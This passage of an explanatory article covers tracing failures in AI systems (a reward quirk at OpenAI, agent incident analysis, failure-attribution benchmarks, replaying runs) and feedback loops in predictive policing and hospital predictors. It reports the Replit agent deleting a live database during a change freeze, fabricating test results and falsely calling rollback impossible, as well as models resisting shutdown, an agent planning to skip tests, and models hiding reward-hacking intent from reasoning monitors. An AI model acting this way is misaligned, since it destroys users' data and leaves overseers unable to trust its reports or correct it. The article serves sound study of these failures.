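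Engineers then looked at training. They compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison is strong evidence because it holds the task constant and examines the reward directly, but it doesn't explain why the reward scored goblins higher.

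The reward applied only to Nerdy training, yet the model also mentioned goblins in other conversations. OpenAI found that during training these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to other conversations. But a separate cause that encouraged creature words everywhere could produce the same pattern. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, and it doesn't report doing so.

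This habit was easier to trace than flattery, partly because a program can count mentions of goblins, while someone has to judge whether praise is deserved. The suspect reward also applied to a labelled part of the training, so the engineers could compare that part with the rest.

Removing the reward did not immediately stop the models from mentioning goblins. OpenAI had used its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before the engineers identified the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI also filtered creature words from its training data and added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins when GPT-5.5 ran in its coding tool, Codex.

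## Failed agent runs: finding the step that decided the outcome

OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing many answers, but when an agent fails at a task, investigators often have only one run to study. That run can contain dozens of steps by several agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, lists possible causes and the evidence needed to check each.

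| Kind of factor | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, records of recent changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in this run | User's instructions, web pages and other inputs, tool permissions and errors |
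| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

"Cognitive errors" in this framework are flaws that anyone can observe in an agent's behaviour. The term doesn't assume that models think as people do. These errors arise from the other factors and come last in the causal chain. Records of the model's reasoning and actions help investigators with all three rows, but companies don't always keep them. When the paper appeared, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose no storage at all.

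### The Replit deletion

Public reports on the Replit agent that deleted SaaStr's live database in July 2025 fill in only part of this table. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was building software by describing to the agent what he wanted. According to Tom's Hardware, he had complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data before he discovered the deletion on the ninth day. A freeze on changes was in force at the time. The agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

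SFist (2025) quotes messages in which the agent said it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. According to the software writer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and recovered his data.

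The clearest contextual factor is that development work and the live site shared a database, which gave the agent access to the live data. A system factor probably contributed too, since the scaffolding apparently did nothing to enforce the freeze.

The cognitive error is harder to identify. The agent may have lost track of the freeze (a failure of observation), or it may have taken the freeze into account and deleted the data anyway (a failure of decision-making). Its reasoning just before the command might show which happened. Its later message about panicking is much weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible confession in reply to an accusing question regardless of why it deleted the data.

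Replit could choose a repair without settling this. Its fixes included separating the databases, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. Wang and colleagues later tested a similar separation in their replication. But separate databases would not stop an agent from giving false information about a rollback, and a customer who believed it could lose recoverable data.

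### Defining the decisive error

Researchers who compare many failed runs usually ask a narrower question, which is where in the run the failure became settled. Most use a definition from Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. A run τ is a series of steps s₁, …, s_T, each taken by one agent. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that follows when someone replaces a mistaken action at step t with a correct one and lets the agents continue. The decisive error is then at step

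t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The step that decided the outcome is the earliest one whose correction would have made the failed run succeed, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent. This definition applies the counterfactual test to one step at a time.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works through a run from the dataset in which agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking. At step 16, another agent, Assistant, left *Demon Slayer* out of the top ten and put the next film, *Wonder Woman 1984*, in its place. The answer given at step 19 was five films, but the correct answer was six.

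Step 12 contains no mistake. Correcting the comparison at step 16 would make the run succeed, and so would replacing the answer at step 19, so the decisive error is the earlier one, at step 16. Without the word "earliest", an investigator could blame whichever agent passed on the wrong number.

### How well models find the step by reading

Zhang and colleagues had language models look for the decisive error in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and judges whether the decisive error has occurred. In binary search, it decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

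Early results were poor. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, cite original step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the dataset's two parts. Deng and colleagues later reran the three methods with newer models and compared them with DeFA, their own method. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2, including those on a subset of a later dataset, Who&When Pro:

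| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On the original dataset, the all-at-once method was the best of the three older methods at identifying the agent and the worst at identifying the exact step, though it was usually within three steps. Some of its misses may come mainly from miscounting. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the transcript and added a reminder of the annotators' instructions, and GPT-4o's step accuracy on one part of the dataset rose from 6% to 24%.

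DeFA first records which steps used the results of earlier ones, as step 16 used the table from step 12. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and has a model choose among the marked steps. With three different models, its step accuracy on Who&When was 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points above the best competing method, but it still named the wrong step in nearly half of those runs.

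Others have trained models to find the decisive step. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that outperformed much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that it was trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. The model's developers produced such labels by replaying runs with changes and by planting errors, but the finished model only reads transcripts.

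*Who&When Pro* also planted errors in successful runs and collected 12,326 failures this way. It replayed each run exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error and let the run continue, keeping the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Labelling the planted error as the cause has a firmer basis than a reader's judgement, because the same run had succeeded without it.

The all-at-once method with GLM-5.2 scores 17.9% on the older dataset and 69.7% on the newer one. The method and model are the same, so the difference must come from the data, and the higher scores don't show that models have become that much better at diagnosis. The newer dataset's labels may be more accurate, or its planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Models are also still poor at identifying the type of error, with a best result of 41% in DeFA.

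High scores can also come from the way researchers label the steps. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was correct in 67% to 96% of cases on their data. Their customer-service agents mostly failed by giving up while the goal was still achievable. No step in such a run made success impossible, so by convention researchers label the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end.

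Replaying the runs showed that only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. The share was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks. On those 66 failures, the last-step rule was hardly better than chance.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule that uses only a step's position. If the rule scores 75%, a method that scores 80% has gained only five points by reading the transcript. The methods they tested did no better than the rule on failures where the agent gave up, though several published systems still clearly beat it on other data. A company whose agents often give up may find it more useful to ask what the agent lacked than which step to blame.

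### Changing a step and running it again

All these transcript readers can only estimate what would have happened after a correction, because nobody makes the correction. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the agent's situation at the suspected point, change one thing and let the agent continue.

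Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, automates much of this. It divides a failed run into trials, each starting with a new plan. For each trial, a language model names a suspected error and rewrites an instruction or plan to correct it. DoVer then restores the saved state, inserts the new text and runs the agents three times.

If at least two of the three runs succeed, DoVer counts the diagnosis as validated. If the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but make little progress, it counts the diagnosis as refuted. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the instruction. Ma and colleagues tried this on failures from two collections of web research tasks, AssistantBench and GAIA:

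| Tasks | Trials | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The refutations are valuable because a reader of the transcript might have accepted those diagnoses. One run failed on a question about a train's arrival time, and the model's proposed explanation was that WebSurfer had not found a data file. WebSurfer had already opened that file. When DoVer instructed WebSurfer to open it again, it did, and the run still failed.

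Inconclusive results can also reveal that an agent lacks a capability, which rewording its instructions can't supply. In one case DoVer told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

A rerun can succeed by luck. If an unedited trial had a 30% chance of success, at least two of three reruns would succeed with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22. An edit that did nothing would therefore count as validated in about one case in five. Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failure. Repeating the trial without an edit would show how often it succeeds anyway.

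Chance also affects the definition of the decisive error, which treats each corrected run as either a success or a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares rates instead. It has the agent choose its action at one step again, reruns the later steps many times, and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. If a run fails 80% of the time with the original action and 35% of the time with newly chosen ones, the original action raises the failure rate by 45 percentage points. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method's only validation so far used two artificial models with known answers.

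They also tested whether a restored run continues from the same situation. They used a fixed program in place of a language model and made its tools fail at random, 5% or 20% of the time. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate.

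The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grades had matched even before this fix, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much such differences matter for a real agent, where the model adds its own randomness. Developers who use a model over the internet often can't make it repeat its choices exactly.

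An investigator also has to decide what to restore. Suppose someone restored the Replit agent's situation just after the deletion and removed every mention of the delete command from the conversation. The agent would continue with an empty database and no record of the deletion, a combination that never occurs in practice. To learn what the deletion caused, the investigator would have to restart the run before it, with the data intact.

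Editing only the history is better suited to studying how an agent responds to what it reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as messages from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent may therefore fail to question a mistake in its own reasoning that it would notice in a message from another source.

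### Runs with several decisive steps

Reruns don't guarantee a single deciding step, because different repairs can each make the same run succeed. Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels on 29 Who&When runs and judged 14 uncertain. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. Five involved poor coordination between agents, and in seven the reviewers found no clear mistake at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

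In one run, a supervising agent told another agent, WebSurfer, to click a control that did not exist. WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, so naming only one leaves out part of what happened.

Uncertain labels also make accuracy scores harder to interpret. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows for several perspectives on a failure and compares a model's answers with a combined set of human answers.

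Choosing the earliest decisive step makes sense for a benchmark, because scoring requires a single answer. Engineers deciding what to fix should consider every point where a change could have saved the run. In the film example, a final check that recounted the shared titles could have caught Assistant's error and many others. That check would come after the decisive error, but it might be the better place to intervene.

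### Categories of failure in multi-agent systems

Finding the step still leaves open what kind of problem it was and how often such problems occur. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues derived a set of 14 failure modes from 150 transcripts. They later applied it to 1,642 transcripts from seven systems, a figure that *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives. Their taxonomy, MAST, has three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

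- **System design:** agents depart from their task or role, or have no clear condition for stopping.
- **Misalignment between agents:** they restart conversations, drift from the task or ignore one another's input.
- **Task verification:** they check results badly or not at all.

The individual failure modes include going ahead with an ambiguous request without asking for clarification and withholding information that another agent needs.

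Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label most of the transcripts. Its labels matched experts' labels 94% of the time, with an agreement of 0.77 after correction for chance, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). If 94% is the raw rate of agreement, chance alone would have given about 74%, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most runs. This is good agreement, but *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judge models disagreed about detailed causes even when given identical inputs and definitions.

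Reliable labels still don't establish causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Cemri and colleagues often found verification failures in successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure in its own agents. Both findings can be true, since verification failures can be common in successful runs and even more common in failed ones. But a hard task might cause both the poor checking and the failure, in which case better checking would help less than the correlation suggests.

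Counts of categories also depend on which tasks researchers include. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a benchmark in which hostile text reaches an agent through either a service's response or a local file. Service responses carried the text in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the labelled tasks. After adjusting for differences between tasks, they could not show that either route was more dangerous.

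Cemri and colleagues have better causal evidence from changing the design of whole systems, which improved results by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as concluding that better base models alone would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy". The experiments show that design can matter, but not which failures would remain with the much stronger models released since.

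### Motives and stated reasons

Explanations that refer to a model's motives are especially hard to test. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that some models resisted shutdown during a task. When researchers at Google DeepMind reran the test with clearer instructions that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. They attributed it to ambiguity in the original instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. Palisade replied with further trials in which some models resisted despite explicit instructions. The results show that wording strongly affects this behaviour, but ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of it. They don't establish what the remaining cases have in common, and a motive to survive is only one possibility.

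A chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, sometimes offers more direct evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Because the plan came before the action, it is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, provided the agent has not altered the transcript.

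But the stated reasoning may not have produced the action. The framework cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, yet their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An investigator who relied on those explanations would have missed the cause.

Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking (earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend) could lead it to hide the intention and continue the behaviour. A suspicious plan in a chain of thought is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a plan does little to rule one out.

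Investigators can test a stated reason like any other suspected cause by removing or rewriting it, rerunning the agent many times and checking whether the action becomes less common. They can also rule out some explanations from the text alone. If the reasoning before the Replit agent's delete command mentioned the freeze, the agent had not simply overlooked it, but reasoning that left out the freeze would not show whether the agent had overlooked it.

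## Predictive policing: a system that trains on its own effects

When police use a crime forecast every day, patrols go where recorded crime is high, officers record more crime because they are there, and the new records train the next forecast. An early error can keep growing even if nobody makes another mistake, so there may be no single forecast that caused the outcome. A failed agent run, by contrast, has a beginning and an end, so an investigator can restore it and change one step.

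Most research on this loop concerns PredPol, software from an American company of the same name founded in 2012. It divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks. For square r at time t, the expected rate of crime is:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ_r is the square's long-term rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the expected rate for a while. θ sets how many further crimes each incident adds to the forecast, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Police then receive a map of the squares with the highest rates for the coming shift.

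The formula treats incidents that residents report the same as incidents that patrols find, but only records of what patrols find depend directly on where the forecast sent officers. Burglary victims call the police wherever the patrols are, whereas police usually record drug possession because an officer found it.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for the loop in drug crime in Oakland, California. To avoid relying on police data, they built a synthetic population with the city's demographic make-up and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each square used illegal drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across the city, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere.

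Lum and Isaac then applied PredPol's published algorithm to the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The algorithm passed on an imbalance already in the records. This result does not involve a loop, because the simulated patrols had no effect on those records.

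A second simulation of the same year modeled the feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes recorded in each square that the algorithm targeted and including the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. Compared with the run without the extra crimes, predicted crime in the targeted squares rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the loop could work but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

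### Drawing balls from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer finds crime at each district's true rate, so the model includes no prejudice or recording errors.

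If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. That value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, so A is as likely to end up with 5% to 15% of the patrols as with 45% to 55%. With ten of each, the final share is typically within about 11 percentage points of half.

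A longer history of recorded incidents makes the outcome depend less on chance but preserves any imbalance in the records. The two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. Even if their true rates had been equal, the urn model would have kept sending about 62% of patrols to the first district indefinitely. If an officer had instead chosen a district each day by tossing a fair coin, the incidents recorded on those patrols would have approached an even split.

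Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime with probability 0.11 and a visit to B with probability 0.10. A has 0.11/0.21 = 52.4% of the crime. If a and b are the numbers of balls, then on an average day:

- a grows by 0.11 × a/(a + b)
- b grows by 0.10 × b/(a + b)

a always grows 1.1 times as fast as b in percentage terms, so a is proportional to b^1.1. The ratio a/b is then proportional to b^0.1, which keeps rising as records accumulate, and A's share of the patrols approaches 100%.

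The system can approach this limit very slowly. Starting from equal counts, b has to grow 58-fold before A receives 60% of the patrols, and about 3.5 billion-fold before it receives 90%, which would take longer than any police department will exist. The process is much faster if the model forgets old incidents, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues also ran a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. In that version, the ratio a/b grows by about 0.1% a day on average, and A goes from half of the patrols to 90% in between six and seven years.

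Larger differences in crime between districts speed up the feedback loop further. For the two Oakland districts, Ensign and colleagues estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. In their simulations with forgetting, that district's share of patrols approached 100% within 1,000 days.

### What residents' reports change

Patrols produce only a small part of most police records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses account for about 80% of reported crimes and police on the scene for about 6%. Residents of both districts report crimes wherever the officer is, which pulls the patrols back towards the true split of crime.

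In the urn, A's share x stops changing when A supplies the same share of the new balls as it has of the old ones. If reports and patrol finds carry equal weight and both match the true crime rates, this happens when:

(0.11x + 0.11) / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x) + 0.21) = x

The solution is x = 53.6%, not far above the correct 52.4%. The same calculation for other cases shows how much the result depends on the source of the records:

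| Crime rates in A and B | Correct share for A | Patrol finds only | Reports and finds weighted equally | 6% of records from patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 and 0.10 | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 75.0% | 100% | 82.3% | 75.9% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the error without removing it. They found that PredPol's algorithm remained susceptible to the feedback loop even when its data included many reports. For burglary or car theft, though, the urn model suggests that the remaining error could be small. The loop is a much greater danger for drug possession, traffic offences and other crimes that are recorded mainly because an officer was present.

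### The repair and its assumptions

The urn goes wrong because the number of new records depends on patrols as well as crime. If A receives a share x of the patrols, its count rises on a given day with probability 0.11x, and B's with probability 0.10(1 − x). Ensign and colleagues cancel the effect of the patrols by discarding some of the incidents that officers find. They keep an incident from A with probability 1 − x and one from B with probability x. The chances of a new record are then:

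- for A, 0.11 × x(1 − x)
- for B, 0.10 × x(1 − x)

The new records arrive in the ratio 11 to 10 whatever the current value of x, so A's share moves towards 52.4%. If A has 90% of the patrols, for example, officers find 0.099 incidents a day there and 0.010 in B. The filter keeps a tenth of the incidents from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves 0.0099 and 0.0090.

In that example, the filter discards about 83% of the incidents officers found. A department could instead keep every incident and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, a method survey statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation. An incident in B would then count ten times. However, a few chance discoveries in a rarely patrolled district could change the whole forecast substantially.

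The repair changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could use it without access to the algorithm, provided it logged where its patrols went. Ensign and colleagues tried the repair on PredPol's algorithm in simulations of the Oakland districts. The forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares, whereas without the repair they varied wildly between runs and did not settle at those shares.

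One assumption behind the reweighting is that every district has some chance of a patrol. The simulated officer chose between two districts at random, but a real department sends its targeted patrols to the squares at the top of a list. If a square never makes the list and no patrol goes there for other reasons, the department has no discoveries from that square to reweight.

The repair also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record a crime in each district. If officers in A search people twice as readily as officers in B, equal crime rates will produce twice as many discoveries per patrol in A. The filter corrects for how often officers visit a district but not for how readily they search people, so it then sends two-thirds of the patrols to A.

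The correction also does not adjust residents' reports, because it applies only to incidents that patrols find. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but victims report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other. If police allocated patrols in proportion to a forecast based entirely on reports, two-thirds would go to the first district. The forecast would be wrong even though there was no feedback loop.

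*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studied this problem with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The simulation used a survey of about 10,000 residents to estimate how many people in each of 19 districts had been victims of crime and how many had reported it to the police. An algorithm similar to PredPol's, trained only on reported crimes, moved its hot spots from high-crime districts with low reporting to districts with higher reporting, some of which had only medium crime.

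The direction of this bias is hard to guess in advance. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which assaults with a black victim and a black offender had the highest reporting rate, at 44%, although many people would expect reporting rates to be lowest in black American neighbourhoods. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people are also more willing to report crimes when they regard the police as just and legitimate. Heavy patrols that damaged this trust could therefore reduce reports and make a district look safer than it is. This loop would be slower and run in the opposite direction, and the filter would miss it.

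Researchers can look for districts whose crime reports seem out of line with those of similar places, as in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026). A police department can use this method to find where its data may be unreliable, but not to correct the data, because the method cannot recover the missing crimes.

### Older hot-spot maps have the same problem

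Police used maps of past crime long before PredPol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to find out whether PredPol was worse than two simpler maps of crime density, one based on the past month and the other on at least a year of records. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of noticing a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The eight set-ups varied the number of officers, whether residents' reports were included, and whether the simulation covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

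PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight set-ups and gave black and white neighbourhoods the most equal shares of police in five. But its patrols became less evenly spread between individual neighbourhoods in all eight. This also happened in six set-ups with the one-month map and in three with the longer one. A city that dropped PredPol and went back to its old maps would therefore still have had a feedback loop, though perhaps a slower one.

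Patrols drifted towards black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only data on aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most set-ups when it used data on all recorded crimes. Semsar and colleagues assumed that police records included every crime and that patrols deterred no one, so their results are better for comparing methods than for predicting what would happen in Baltimore.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 simulation that comes closer to a counterfactual test. In it, Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes at random and sent police to the ten regions that PredPol ranked highest. Hot spots formed within 48 days, even though the crimes were not clustered. When the researchers removed the feedback and kept the same crimes, no hot spots appeared. This is good evidence that the feedback was necessary, but Semsar and colleagues point out that limiting the police to ten regions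 may have mattered too.

### Objections and evidence from the field

PredPol's developers objected that the Oakland study tested a use they did not sell. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the company said its forecasts used neither arrests nor drug offences. The makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said their data came from victims' reports. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which published Lum's account of the study, replies to critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop would make even representative data unrepresentative if officers found extra crime in the places they targeted. That is logically correct, but the developers dispute the condition, and a simulation that assumes extra discoveries can't settle the dispute.

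The best-known field trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported its effects on crime. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target squares chosen by either the algorithm or a police analyst. Which of the two was used each day was random, and the officers did not know which it was.

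*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the algorithm's days with arrests on the analysts' days. It found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of those arrested (p = 0.70, so chance alone would often produce a difference at least this large). Arrests inside the target squares roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those squares also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions. In the third, they were lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

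This is useful evidence against the claim that PredPol's maps immediately led to more biased arrests than the analysts' maps did. It is much weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because days with each kind of map alternated within the same divisions and added to the same crime records, so any distortion from one day's patrols could affect both maps later. The analysts' choices may also have been biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests were biased under both conditions, and they had no data on stops that did not lead to an arrest. They also warn against applying their result to systems that use data on arrests or on crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. Akpinar and colleagues note that the study's researchers had ties to PredPol.

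A trial in Pittsburgh casts more doubt on the idea that patrols lead to extra crime records. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Officers can record crimes without arresting anyone, but four arrests is far too few to drive a feedback loop based on arrest data.

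*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) is the closest study of individual squares, using data from an American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in their PredPol forecasts, which changed the squares on their maps. The software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare places police were told to patrol with similar places that would have been on the map without the change.

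Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents for every 1,000 squares. Recorded traffic incidents may have increased, but the evidence for this was weaker. Racial disparities in arrests also widened. The disparity for serious violent crime widened because arrests of white people fell, while the disparity for traffic incidents may have widened because arrests of black people rose.

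Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the forecast uses. Patrols that deter burglary lower the next forecast for that square, so the loop limits itself. The lower forecast can still mislead a department into withdrawing patrols from a square that is quiet only because of them. If the forecast used traffic offences, more patrols would produce more records, which would lead to more patrols, as in the urn. PredPol was not using traffic data in this jurisdiction, so Jabri's results support one link in a runaway loop but don't show that one occurred. To test for a runaway loop in a live system, a department would have to vary some patrols deliberately and track the effect on later forecasts.

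### What became of the forecasts

Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a 2014 survey in which 38% of police representatives said their departments already had predictive policing software and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years. But Oakland, the city in Lum and Isaac's simulation, turned it down, and nearby Richmond and Milpitas ended their contracts with PredPol. Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, then closed in 2023.

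By then, journalists had examined its actual forecasts. *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021), published by Gizmodo, reports the pattern described in its title. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could biased reports, real differences in crime or a lasting imbalance in the original records. The AI Incident Database files both this investigation and Lum and Isaac's simulation under incident 54, although the investigation examined forecasts that police received and the simulation used a system that Oakland never bought.

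Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Because the ban concerns predictions about people, it generally doesn't cover maps that predict where crime will happen. In the United States, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* finds no consistent national framework for police AI. The state laws it describes cover matters such as AI-written police reports, facial recognition and drones, but not the records that prediction systems may be trained on.

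Research on the loop in 2025 and 2026 still relies mainly on simulations, including the Baltimore study and *FairSense* (2025), which models how unfairness develops over time in several kinds of system. Meanwhile, police are still starting new trials. In February 2026, the University of South Florida and police in Sarasota began a pilot to forecast crime and help plan patrols in real time, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report. A pilot is the easiest time to start logging where each patrol went and whether each record came from a resident or an officer. Without both details, nobody can apply Ensign and colleagues' repair later.

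## A search-engine predictor and hospital risk scores: detecting a feedback loop

A company whose predictor runs online can test for a feedback loop by changing its published predictions very slightly. A police department would find such an experiment much harder. In a hospital, where a prediction may decide who gets treatment, the experiment is harder to justify, but an undetected loop can also do more harm.

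### Why accuracy checks miss loops

Most organisations monitor a predictor by comparing its predictions with what happened. This works for weather forecasts, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. When people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome, so the comparison can make the predictor look more or less accurate than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, clinicians may choose supportive care over life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, a follow-up visit may prevent the readmission. This self-defeating prediction looks like a false alarm, even though it helped keep the patient out of hospital.

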